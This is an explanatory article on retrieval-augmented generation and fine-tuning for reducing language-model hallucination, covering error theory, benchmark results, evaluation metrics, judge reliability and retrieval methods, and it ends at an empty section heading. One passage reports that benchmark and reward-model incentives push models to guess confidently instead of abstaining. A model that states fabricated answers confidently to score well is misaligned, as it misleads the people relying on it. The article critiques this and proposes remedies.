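# Retrieval-augmented generation and domain fine-tuning as remedies for inaccurate language-model output

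## Why language models give wrong answers and what the two remedies change

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and domain fine-tuning are two widely used ways to make a language model's answers more accurate in a particular field, such as medicine, law or one company's products. In RAG, a program searches a document collection for material relevant to a question and gives it to the model with the question. In fine-tuning, engineers train an already trained model further on a smaller, selected set of data. Both are used to reduce false statements, which language models write as fluently as true ones, so a reader who does not already know the answer will struggle to tell them apart. A fluent statement that is false or unsupported is usually called a hallucination, though the definition varies between studies.

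### Weights and context

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next token is. A token is a word or a fragment of a word. To produce an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, and large models have hundreds of billions of them. Developers set the weights in pretraining by running a huge body of text through the model. At each token, the training procedure compares the model's prediction with the actual next token, then shifts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. The procedure reduces the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The value of −log p is close to zero when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. The formula does not measure whether the text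 is true, so a false sentence that many people have written shapes the weights as effectively as a true one. Developers then put this "base model" through post-training, which uses example dialogues and ratings of the model's answers to turn it from a model that continues text into an assistant.

A model's training text ends at a date called the knowledge cutoff. Retraining is expensive, so a model can stay in use long after that date with outdated weights. The training text also covers events shortly before the cutoff incompletely, because people go on writing about an event for years. A model whose text ends a month after an event was trained on only the first few reports of it.

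When answering, a model can also use the question, the conversation so far and any supplied documents. The context window is the maximum amount of text, measured in tokens, that the model can process at once. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, lists a window of one million tokens, or about 1,500 A4 pages, for Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading model of November 2026. Processing this text does not change the model's weights, and the text does not carry over to a new conversation.

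A fact in an answer can come from the model's weights or from the context. In *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, a review of RAG, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call the knowledge in the weights "parametric knowledge" and attribute RAG's success to language models' ability to condition their output on evidence in the context. A model works closed-book when it answers from the weights alone, with no documents supplied.

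### Facts that the weights do not hold

Some facts are too rare in the training text for a model to learn. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a theoretical paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

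Their explanation starts from an easier task. Take a pile of statements, half of them correct and half random errors, and sort it into valid and invalid. Any language model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model which sorts badly must also write errors, at a rate of at least

err ≥ 2 · err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

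Here err_sort is the share of statements sorted wrongly, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the actual frequencies. For birthdays, the second term is tiny because each correct date has 364 wrong ones. The third is small after pretraining, because a model with a large δ could lower its training loss by rescaling its probabilities, so only the first term can be large. If a birthday never appeared in the training text, the model can only guess when sorting, so err_sort is close to one half and the error rate in writing approaches 1.

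Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn one only if it appears in the training text. Kalai and colleagues use an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of items that appear exactly once in a sample approximates the share of cases the sample missed. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. The birthdays at risk are those of people mentioned only in an obituary, rather than those that appear many times, like Einstein's.

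The theorem assumes error-free training text. Real text contains errors, so actual rates can be higher. A model can still avoid errors entirely by always outputting "I don't know". According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), a paper on measuring how reliable users find these systems, Xu and colleagues proved in 2024 that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucination is inevitable. Their counterexample is a database of questions and answers plus a calculator, which outputs "I don't know" to everything else. The two results are compatible because Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, including an admission of ignorance. The difference between a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance matters a great deal to someone who has to rely on the answers. Abstention, meaning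 that the model declines to answer or states that it does not know, comes up again with both remedies.

Facts that changed after the training cutoff cause a different kind of error, which doesn't depend on how rare the fact is. If the old fact was very common in the training text, the model gives it a high probability and the answer shows no sign of doubt.

Private facts, such as a hospital's own protocol, the terms of a contract or the state of a customer's order, were never in the training text, so a bigger model does not help. Wang and colleagues think stronger models have made RAG less necessary in general, but they still list private and real-time information among the cases that need it.

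### Errors with the facts in plain view

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has all the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, and two other assistants of early 2025 did no better, with answers as high as 7. This is partly because the model receives the word as tokens, something like D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1. Current models rarely make this mistake, but the same kind of failure occurs in professional work when a model has the right figures and combines them wrongly.

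The way language models are tested also encourages guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Any guess that might be right therefore scores higher on average than an abstention. Even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores an average of 0.1 points. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, though possibly less than for a fair answer containing a hallucination. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests will end up with models that guess.

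One proposed remedy is to state the penalty for wrong answers in the question. The model would be instructed to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t. A correct answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose t/(1−t) points. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, so a model with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 9(1−p) if it answers. This is positive only when p exceeds 0.9, so the model does better to abstain when p is lower.

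Human raters may push in the same direction as the benchmarks. Post-training often uses a "reward model", a second model trained to predict people's ratings of answers. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) describes how this model learns the raters' preference for confident, fluent replies, so that a plausible fabrication can score higher than an admission of ignorance. Kalai and colleagues do credit post-training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Their case against the benchmarks rests on incentives and on the survey of ten tests; they did not change the scoring and retrain a model. The argument is still convincing, and it fits the measurements below, which show that the model with the most correct answers can also be one that guesses freely.

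### How often leading models are wrong closed-book

The benchmark AA-Omniscience measures both things at once, what a model can recall and whether it holds back when it cannot. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, drew its questions from authoritative sources in 42 topics, among them law, health, business and software. Each has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The model gets no documents and no tools, and the instructions tell it that abstaining is better than answering wrongly. A second model grades each reply as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a), and two formulas follow:

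net score = 100 · (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model did not answer correctly. A rate of 60% means that the model gave a wrong answer to 60% of those questions and a partial answer or none to the rest. It does not mean that 60% of all answers are false, because the rate excludes the questions that the model got right.

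The current version has 3,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis asks each model every question once. On the firm's results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference between the two is the share of questions it answered wrong, 22%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the best net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it got about 59% of the questions right and only about 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to more than a third. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

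Those rankings do not include two newer models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra second in accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, and reports that it has a hallucination rate of 59%, despite instructions to abstain when unsure.

These figures overstate the error rate an ordinary user would see, because the designers wanted questions that only an expert could answer and tested them on leading models to make sure they were hard. Accuracy has also risen quickly. In November 2025 the best accuracy that Jackson and colleagues recorded was 39%, for GPT-5 and Grok 4. Scores from the two versions are not strictly comparable, but Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped the questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on the new set, so the rise to 68% probably understates the gain. Models now hold many more facts, but only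 some of them guess less than they used to.

### One changed fact under each remedy

Both remedies are older than today's assistants. Wang and colleagues trace RAG to a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues. Fine-tuning is older still. Image-recognition researchers were already reusing trained networks this way in the early 2010s, and the method became standard for language around 2018, with systems such as Google's BERT.

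An invented example shows what each remedy does. For ten years, the maximum dose of a drug called belvostat was 40 mg a day. In June 2026, the regulator halved it to 20 mg after reports of kidney damage. A hospital uses a model whose training text ends in January 2026 and includes thousands of pages giving the old dose. A nurse who asks the model for the maximum dose closed-book, with no retrieved documents, gets a confident but outdated answer of 40 mg.

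With RAG, the hospital puts its current drug guide into a searchable collection, cut into short passages. A search program takes the nurse's question, finds the passage with the revised dose, and places it beside the question in the context window. The model's weights still hold the old figure, but the model usually follows the context, so the nurse reads "20 mg" with a reference that she can open and check. If the search is switched off, the model goes back to answering 40 mg, because its weights have not changed. If the regulator revises the dose again, a pharmacist replaces one page. The weak point is the search, because the model can just as easily follow an outdated leaflet left in the collection. Wang and colleagues cite tests in which models relied heavily on the retrieved text whether it was correct or not.

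To fine-tune the model, engineers write a set of training examples, perhaps a few hundred differently worded questions about belvostat, each with 20 mg as the answer, and train the model further on them. Suppose the model first gives "20" a probability of 0.02 at the point where the dose belongs. The loss on that token is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9. Training adjusts the weights until the probability is, say, 0.9 and the loss about 0.1. The nurse now gets 20 mg without a search or a document. However, she has no source page to check, because the new dose is stored in the same billions of weights as everything else the model has learned, and the next revision will need another training run. The change also may not carry over to questions the examples did not cover, such as whether a patient already on 30 mg should stay on it. Unlike a single retrieved page, fine-tuning can change how the model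 answers every question, including which abbreviations and units it uses, whether its answers are a practical length for a busy ward, and when it declines to answer and refers the nurse to a pharmacist.

RAG works well when a dose has changed, and it should work about as well for rare or private facts. It does not prevent calculation errors. If the dose depends on body weight, the model can have the correct passage in its context and still multiply wrongly. The model may also still guess. Kalai and colleagues state that their analysis covers models that search, and a model tuned to right-or-wrong scoring will still tend to produce a number when the search finds nothing.

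## Finding out what kind of error there is and measuring a repair

A team cannot tell from wrong answers alone what to repair. Better search can find a page that the system missed, but it cannot correct a dose that the model miscalculated. Before choosing a remedy, the team can collect a test set, run the model on it under three conditions and see where the answers go wrong.

### The test set

Each item needs a question, a reference answer and the gold passage, meaning the passage known to contain the answer. The best questions are ones that users actually asked, with their abbreviations and typing errors left in. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Bing search logs. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations backed by the US standards institute NIST. The organisers collected the questions close to the contest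 date so that they would be current and models would be less likely to have trained on them.

A team without logs can write its own questions. Brabant (2026), in *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts*, describes how employees of the telecoms company Orange read internal documents page by page, wrote up to five questions on each page and marked the words that held the answer. But people who write questions with the page open tend to borrow its wording, which makes the search look better than it is. The Orange set had 96 questions, 15 of which the documents could not answer. Unanswerable questions belong in any test set because they show whether the system abstains when it should.

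### Three runs of the same questions

Suppose the hospital from the belvostat case collects 400 questions from its nurses. It tests the model on them first with no documents, then with the passage known to contain the answer, and finally with the full retrieval system.

| Run | Right answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 208 | 52% |
| Gold passage supplied | 360 | 90% |
| Full system | 284 | 71% |

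The 38-point gap between the closed-book and gold-passage scores is roughly what a perfect search could add for this model. The full system gains 19 of those points and loses the other 19 in retrieval. The remaining 10 points are questions the model gets wrong even with the right text. These need a stronger model, different instructions or fine-tuning rather than better search, unless the reference answer is wrong, which is worth checking first.

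The same comparison works for single questions. *EvalMem* (2026), a method for diagnosing systems that store long-term memories, checks two answers against a reference answer, the system's own and one generated from ideal context. If only the system's answer is wrong, the fault is in what the search delivered. If both are wrong, the fault is in the generation.

If the model answers correctly when given only the gold passage but fails in the full system, the search may have missed that passage, or it may have returned it among four others and the model followed the wrong one. The log of retrieved passages shows which happened. *Doctor-RAG* (2026) checks the answer's format before its evidence or reasoning, because an automatic comparison can mark "27 years old" wrong when the reference is "27".

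Published breakdowns of errors are a poor substitute for diagnosing a system's own errors. *FAIR-RAG* (2025) sorted 200 failures of one system by cause and found that retrieval was the most common, at 32.5%. Retrieval's share was 47% on TriviaQA, a set of questions about obscure facts.

The overall scores can also hide answers that retrieval spoils. Pandey (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, separated the questions that each model could answer closed-book ("known") from the rest ("unknown") and calculated

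net change = share unknown · gain on unknown − share known · loss on known

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval. With ordinary retrieval, it correctly answered 8.0% of the questions it had previously missed but gave wrong answers to 51.2% of those it had got right, so its overall accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points (0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3). Pandey tested no model larger than 8 billion weights, so these losses are weak evidence about today's leading models. He counted a passage as "gold" if it contained the answer string, which some passages may have done by chance.

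The split is useful with any model. If the hospital's system keeps 190 of the 208 known answers and adds 94 of the 192 unknown ones, retrieval has gained 94 answers and lost 18. Those 18 are worth reading first, since they may lead to an outdated leaflet in the collection.

### Telling an improvement from chance

A score on 400 questions is only an estimate of how the system would do on all the questions nurses might ask. The 95% margin of error is about

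1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of right answers and n the number of questions. At 71% of 400 questions, the margin is 4.4 points either way. With 96 questions it would be 9 points.

Suppose the hospital adds a reranker, a slower and more accurate model that reorders the retriever's first results, and the score rises from 284 (71%) to 300 (75%). This four-point gain is smaller than the margin of error. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time.

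But both versions answered the same questions, and McNemar's test makes use of that. It ignores every question on which the two versions were both right or both wrong and looks only at those that changed. Say the reranker fixed 30 answers and broke 14. If it made no real difference, each of the 44 changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test statistic is

(30 − 14)² / (30 + 14) = 5.8

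Chance alone would give a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. The exact probability of getting a split at least this uneven from coin tosses is about 0.023, so the hospital has fair evidence that the reranker helps.

The evidence is weaker if the reranker was the best of several things the team tried. Pandey made 24 comparisons and therefore divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by 24, to about 0.002. With only five attempts, the threshold would be 0.01, and the reranker's result would not meet it. The test also weights every answer equally, so someone should still read the 14 that broke.

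### Measuring what the search found

Two old measures from search research cover the basics:

precision = relevant passages retrieved / all passages retrieved

recall = relevant passages retrieved / all relevant passages in the collection

If the collection holds two relevant passages and the search returns five passages, one of them relevant, precision is 0.2 (one of five) and recall is 0.5 (one of two). The unit counted matters. Brabant first counted a search as successful if it returned any part of the right document, but that score barely correlated with people's ratings of the answers (0.05). Counting the share of the marked words that the search returned raised the correlation to 0.35.

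Neither measure takes account of order. Context precision does, and it is one of the measures in RAGAS, a widely used toolkit for scoring RAG systems. Let v_k be 1 if the passage at rank k is useful and 0 if not, and let P_k be the share of useful passages among the first k. Then

context precision = Σ(v_k · P_k) / Σv_k

Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, point out that passages below the last useful one do not affect the score from this formula. If the top passage is useful and the four beneath it are irrelevant, context precision is a perfect 1, although plain precision is 0.2.

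Coverage is the measure closest to what the reader needs:

coverage = reference-answer statements that the passages support / all reference-answer statements

In RAGAS, context recall is the share of the reference answer's claims that the retrieved passages support. If the reference answer gives the belvostat dose and a kidney warning, and the passages contain only the dose, context recall is one half.

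### Measuring the answer

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly, and it depends on how strictly the grader compares each answer with the reference. When Pandey also accepted wordy and partial matches, one score rose from 14.6% to about 21%.

Groundedness shows whether the answer follows from the passages. Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, the paper that introduced the toolkit, call it faithfulness and define it as

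groundedness = statements that the passages support / all statements in the answer

An answer that repeats an outdated leaflet gets a groundedness score of 1, so groundedness cannot replace accuracy. However, measuring it requires no reference answer, so a team can track it on live questions.

Thakur and colleagues give each cited passage 1 point if it fully supports its sentence, 0.5 if it partially supports it and 0 if it doesn't support it. Citation precision is the total points divided by the number of citations, and citation recall is the total points divided by the number of sentences. For example, suppose an answer has three sentences, and the first has a citation that fully supports it, the second has one that partially supports it and the third has none. Its precision is 1.5/2, or 0.75, and its recall is 1.5/3, or 0.5.

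Answer relevance is meant to show whether the answer addresses the question. In RAGAS, a model reads the answer and writes n questions that it would fit. The program turns these and the original question into embeddings, lists of numbers that lie close together for texts of similar meaning, and averages the similarity:

answer relevance = (1/n) · Σ sim(q, q_i)

The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true, and it gives an honest "I don't know" a score of zero. It is also a weak test of contextual relevance, which is how well an answer fits the place, the reader and the purpose. If a British nurse asks about a dose limit, an answer with the American limit resembles the question as closely as one with the British limit. People who know the setting have to write contextual relevance into the scoring instructions.

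Longer answers mix true and false statements, so a single verdict tells little. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split generated biographies into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information, and checked them against Wikipedia:

factual precision = facts that the source supports / all facts in the answer

A model's FActScore is its average score over the prompts it answered. ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023, with about 35 facts per biography. The method assumes that whether the source supports a fact is beyond dispute, that all facts matter equally and that the source does not contradict itself. Because the score excludes abstentions and ignores omissions, a model can raise it by writing less.

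Later methods fix some of this. SAFE, as *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) describes it, adds a recall term that reaches its maximum once an answer contains K supported facts. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) lists the "vital" facts that a good answer must contain and measures the share that the answer fully supports. In medicine, splitting answers into claims also causes errors. *MedScore* (2025) lists lost conditions among these errors, as when "20 mg if kidney function is normal" becomes "20 mg". *VetScore* (2026), which weights claims in veterinary answers by risk, reports mostly minor faults in 11 of 120 hand-checked splits.

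None of these measures settles how to compare a wrong answer with an abstention. The penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed does, written here as λ:

penalised score = (right − λ · wrong) / questions

Suppose the hospital's original system gave 284 right answers, 90 wrong ones and 26 abstentions, and a more cautious version gave 268 right, 32 wrong and 100 abstentions. The original has higher accuracy, 71% to 67%. If a wrong answer subtracts three times what a right one adds (λ = 3), the cautious version scores higher, 0.43 to 0.035. The hospital should set λ according to the harm a wrong answer does, before it sees the results.

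### How far to trust a model judge

Checking statements by hand is expensive (Min and colleagues paid about $4 per biography), so most teams use a model judge, a language model given the answer, the passages and scoring instructions. To score groundedness, the RAGAS judge splits the answer into short statements, then gives a reason and a yes or no on whether the passages support each one. A judge that checks the answer only against the passages cannot detect an error in the passages themselves.

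In Es and colleagues' first test of RAGAS, its scores matched human judgments 95% of the time on which of two answers was more grounded in the source. This comparison was easy because ChatGPT had written one answer in each pair without seeing the source. Agreement was 78% on answer relevance and 70% on whether the passages were free of irrelevant material.

Language-model judges do well at ranking whole systems. Thakur and colleagues had GPT-4o and human assessors judge 45 systems, and the two rankings were close (a rank correlation above 0.79, where 1 means the same order). On single sentences, GPT-4o and the assessors chose the same one of three labels only 56% of the time. GPT-4o was more lenient, finding no support in 1,211 of 6,742 cases, while the assessors found none in 2,338. The assessors were not clearly right, since another person who rechecked 537 cases agreed more often with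 GPT-4o than with them.

A judge can also agree with people on most statements and still miss the errors a hospital needs to find. Rehman and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, acting as the judge, and two people check 383 statements from answers about three documents. The judge matched the people on 90% to 93% of the statements, but nearly all of them were supported, so a judge that approved everything would have done about as well. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no more than chance. Kappa was 0.60 to 0.75 between the two people but only −0.01 to 0.30 between the judge and the people, because the judge seldom picked out the same unsupported statements as they did.

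A stronger judge model comes closer to expert ratings but still doesn't match them. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), GPT-5.1 and two experts scored the groundedness of 50 answers. GPT-5.1's scores had a correlation of at least 0.77 with each expert's, while the experts' scores had a correlation of 0.96 with each other. GPT-5.1's scores also tended to be slightly high.

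Other judges are too strict. When GPT-4o judged answers about video games in *ChronoPlay* (2025), the answers it passed were almost always correct, but it passed only 65% of the answers that experts accepted. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five older judges and found that they tended to reject correct paraphrases and to miss small errors in text copied almost word for word. The same judge could overstate the error rate on one dataset and understate it on another, so a team cannot know in advance whether its measured error rate will be too high or too low.

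It can measure it, though. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use two numbers from a sample that people have labelled: the share of right answers that the judge passes (sensitivity) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (specificity). Then

corrected accuracy = (judged accuracy + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 would report the hospital's closed-book score of 52% as about 61% and its gold-passage score of 90% as 84%, shrinking the gap from 38 points to 23. The formula recovers the true figures, but the labelled sample has to be fairly large. In one of Lee and colleagues' cases, it took about 200 answers to narrow the 95% interval to less than 10 points in total width.

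The correction can make a comparison of two models less accurate if the team labels answers from only one. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that a judge could grade one model's biology answers far more accurately than another's. Applying one model's correction to both made the better model appear clearly worse. The same could happen when comparing RAG with fine-tuning, because they produce answers in different styles and a judge may well grade one style more accurately. The hospital should label answers from both, and use a judge other than the model that wrote them.

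A judge's scores may correlate with human ratings without measuring answer quality. Brabant gives the example of a measure that only detects whether a question is easy. Its scores would correlate with the ratings because easy questions get better answers, but it would give every system the same score. Testing the judge on answers from at least two systems reveals this problem.

### Why published hallucination rates do not compare

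Researchers define hallucination in different ways. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where he lives. The model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while one who studies general questions would call it true. Liu and colleagues argue that every study should state what it counts as the truth and which source takes priority when sources conflict. Otherwise, a claim that a method "reduces hallucinations by 40%" has no clear meaning.

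The belvostat case shows the same split in RAG. If the search returns the old leaflet and the model answers 40 mg, the answer is grounded but false. If the model ignores the leaflet and answers 20 mg, the answer is true but ungrounded. A study that checks answers against the retrieved passages counts only the 20 mg answer as a hallucination, while one that checks them against the facts counts only the 40 mg answer.

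Rates can differ even when everyone agrees on which answers are wrong, because they can be calculated from different totals. The hospital's original system gave 90 wrong answers, which is 22.5% of all questions, 24% of those it attempted and 78% of those it did not get right. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rates use the last formula. By that formula, the cautious version, with 32 wrong answers and 100 abstentions, also has a rate of 24%. Both systems could therefore be advertised as having a 24% hallucination rate, even though the original gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

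## Finding the right passages

The hospital's system could have lost the 19 points at any step of retrieval, and a fault in an early step limits every later one.

### Preparing and splitting the documents

A program first has to turn the files into plain text. A PDF converter may read across both columns of a page, drop a footer into the middle of a sentence, or separate the numbers in a dosing table from their headings. The figure 20 is then still in the collection, but a search for belvostat's maximum dose may not find it. Reading a few dozen random passages is a quick way to find such errors. Someone should also remove duplicates and withdrawn versions, because the old leaflet matches the nurse's question about as well as the new one does.

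The program then splits each document into passages. The simplest method cuts after a fixed number of tokens, even if that splits a sentence. Sentence-based splitting fills each passage with whole sentences up to a size limit. Semantic splitting also compares the embeddings of neighbouring sentences and keeps similar ones together.

Passage length matters because each passage usually gets a single embedding. If a long passage covers belvostat's uses, side effects, storage and dose, its embedding blends all four and is only moderately close to that of a question about the dose. A single sentence such as "The maximum is now 20 mg a day" matches the question better but does not name the drug.

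*A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering* (Bennani and Moslonka, 2026) compared ways of splitting documents into passages, using Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers in Wikipedia. Sentence-based splitting takes less computation than semantic splitting and did as well until the language model received more than about 5,000 tokens of passages. Both did better than fixed-length splitting. Bennani and Moslonka recommend passages of 150 to 300 tokens. When passages were longer, fewer fitted into the same space, and the model more often replied that the context was insufficient.

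Many systems repeat the end of each passage at the start of the next, so that a fact on the boundary stays whole in at least one of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives an example with 512-token passages and an overlap of 64 tokens. A document of L tokens, split into passages of W tokens with an overlap of O, produces

number of passages = (L − O) / (W − O), rounded up

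so a 10,000-token drug guide becomes 23 passages instead of 20. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable benefit from overlaps of up to 20%, which enlarge the index by a quarter. Their retriever was SPLADE, a trained form of keyword search, and their reader was a small model with 8 billion weights. A team that uses embeddings or fixed-length cuts should test overlap itself.

The best passage length for searching may be too short for the language model to answer from. "Small-to-big" retrieval searches short passages but gives the model the larger section around each match. *Development of a Retrieval-Augmented Generation Virtual Assistant for Enhanced Information Discovery* (2026) lists this method among the planned tests for a Rubin Observatory assistant that currently uses 1,000-character passages for both searching and answering.

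### Keeping the title and date

Splitting also removes context. "The maximum is now 20 mg a day" may come from a page headed "Belvostat, revised June 2026", but the sentence contains neither the drug's name nor the date. The program can easily fix this by copying the title, section heading and date into each passage before indexing it. The search can then use the dates to leave out superseded versions, and the reader can tell which of two conflicting passages is newer.

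Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested the effect of adding only a paper's title to each of its passages before embedding. The search covered about 280 papers, and the questions referred to a paper by an author's surname or two or three words of its title. Adding titles raised the share of questions with all the needed evidence in the top ten passages from 43.5% to 61.0%. All five models tested then gave better answers and abstained less often on questions that the papers could answer. The models received passages in the same layout as before, so the gain came from the search. About half the questions named an author, and titles don't include author names, so adding those names might have helped further.

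In September 2024, Anthropic introduced contextual retrieval, in which a language model reads the whole document and writes 50 to 100 tokens of background for each passage, such as which company and quarter a revenue figure refers to. The retrieval system indexes this background with the passage. In Anthropic's tests, the share of relevant passages missing from the top 20 results fell from 5.7% to 3.7% with embeddings alone, to 2.9% when a keyword index also used the background, and to 1.9% when a reranker was added.

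### Keyword search

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It adds up a score for each word t of the question:

score = Σ IDF(t) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · len/avg))

IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5))

Here f is how many times the word occurs in the passage, len is the passage's length, and avg is the average length of all passages. N is the number of passages in the collection, and n is the number that contain the word. The constants k and b are commonly set to about 1.2 and 0.75.

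IDF, short for inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 passages, of which 20 contain "belvostat" and 2,000 contain "maximum". The weights are then 6.19 and 1.61. A passage of average length that contains each word once scores 7.80. One that contains "maximum" ten times but not "belvostat" scores only 3.16, because each repetition adds less to the score than the one before. Without that limit, it would score 16.1 and rank above the first passage. The length term corrects for the fact that longer passages contain more words. In a passage of twice the average length, one occurrence counts for 0.71 instead of 1.

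BM25 needs no training and works well for drug names, product codes and clause numbers. But it scores passages by the words they share with the query, so if a nurse asks for the "ceiling dose" of belvostat and the guide uses "maximum", the match in meaning doesn't raise the passage's score.

### Embedding search

An embedding model can match "ceiling" with "maximum". It computes an embedding p for each passage in advance and an embedding q for the question when it arrives, and the program ranks the passages by the cosine of the angle between the two:

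cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| · |p|)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Comparing a question with millions of passages one by one would take too long, so large systems use an approximate index that checks only the most promising areas and occasionally misses a close match.

The model learns these positions from questions paired with passages that answer them. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, describe a common recipe, which minimises

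loss = −ln [ e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + Σ e^(s₋/τ)) ]

where s₊ is the question's similarity to the right passage, each s₋ is its similarity to a wrong one, and τ is a small constant that magnifies the differences. Killingback and colleagues set τ to 0.02 in one group of models. If the right passage has a similarity of 0.70 and a single wrong one has 0.66, the right one gets a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Widening the gap from 0.04 to 0.10 brings the loss below 0.01.

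What an embedding model learns depends on which wrong passages are in its training data. If the question is about a drug's maximum dose, the model learns almost nothing about doses from a passage on car parking, so developers add "hard negatives", such as a passage giving the maximum dose of a different drug. Some supposed negatives do answer the question, so developers often add a second loss that trains the embedding model to reproduce the score differences of a more accurate "teacher" model, which will score two good passages about equally. A team can also train the embedding model on questions from its own field.

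Longer embeddings can hold more detail but take up more storage. Killingback and colleagues tested embeddings of 32 to more than 28,000 numbers. On questions similar to the training data, results kept improving with length, but by smaller and smaller amounts. On less similar tasks, the effect was harder to predict, and longer embeddings sometimes did worse.

Unlike keyword search, embedding search almost always returns something on the right topic, so its errors look plausible. It might return the dose of a related drug, or belvostat's dose for children. If the log contains many such near misses, the system probably needs keyword search as well.

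### Merging and reranking

Running both searches produces two rankings with scores on different scales. A BM25 score of 7.80 and a cosine of 0.70 cannot sensibly be added. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Gordon Cormack and colleagues published in 2009, ignores the scores and uses only the ranks:

fused score = Σ 1 / (60 + rank)

| Passage | Keyword rank | Embedding rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
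| A | 1 | 5 | 1/61 + 1/65 = 0.0318 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 |

B wins narrowly, although A came first in one of the lists, because the constant 60 makes the top ranks nearly equal in value. With a constant of 1, A would win by 0.67 to 0.58. The method therefore favours passages that both searches find, sometimes too much. A passage that comes first in the keyword list but is missing from the other list scores 0.0164, while one ranked 60th in both scores 0.0167. If the only passage with the right product code keeps ending up far down the merged list, this may be why.

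A reranker can correct such mistakes because it reads the question and the passage together, whereas an embedding model processes them separately. It can therefore check whether the 20 mg in the passage is a maximum dose or a starting dose. This takes too long for a whole collection, so a fast search usually supplies 20 to 100 candidates and the reranker puts them in order, as Kartal, Kose and colleagues (2025) describe in *RAGSmith*. The reranker cannot recover a passage that the first search missed, so a team should check recall in the top 50 or 100 before adding one. Reranking should help if the gold passage is often in 30th place, but if the passage isn't there at all, the fault is in the first search or an earlier step.

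Kartal and colleagues also tested how these parts work together, using a program that tried about 100 of 46,080 possible combinations for each of six subjects, including law and medicine, with 100 questions per subject. The best combinations beat a basic system by 3.8% on average, though chance may account for part of the gain because the program tried so many combinations on so few questions. Embedding search was the strongest retrieval method they tried in every subject, but whether reranking or query expansion helped depended on the subject, so the test gives little reason to install every component by default.

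### Rewriting the question

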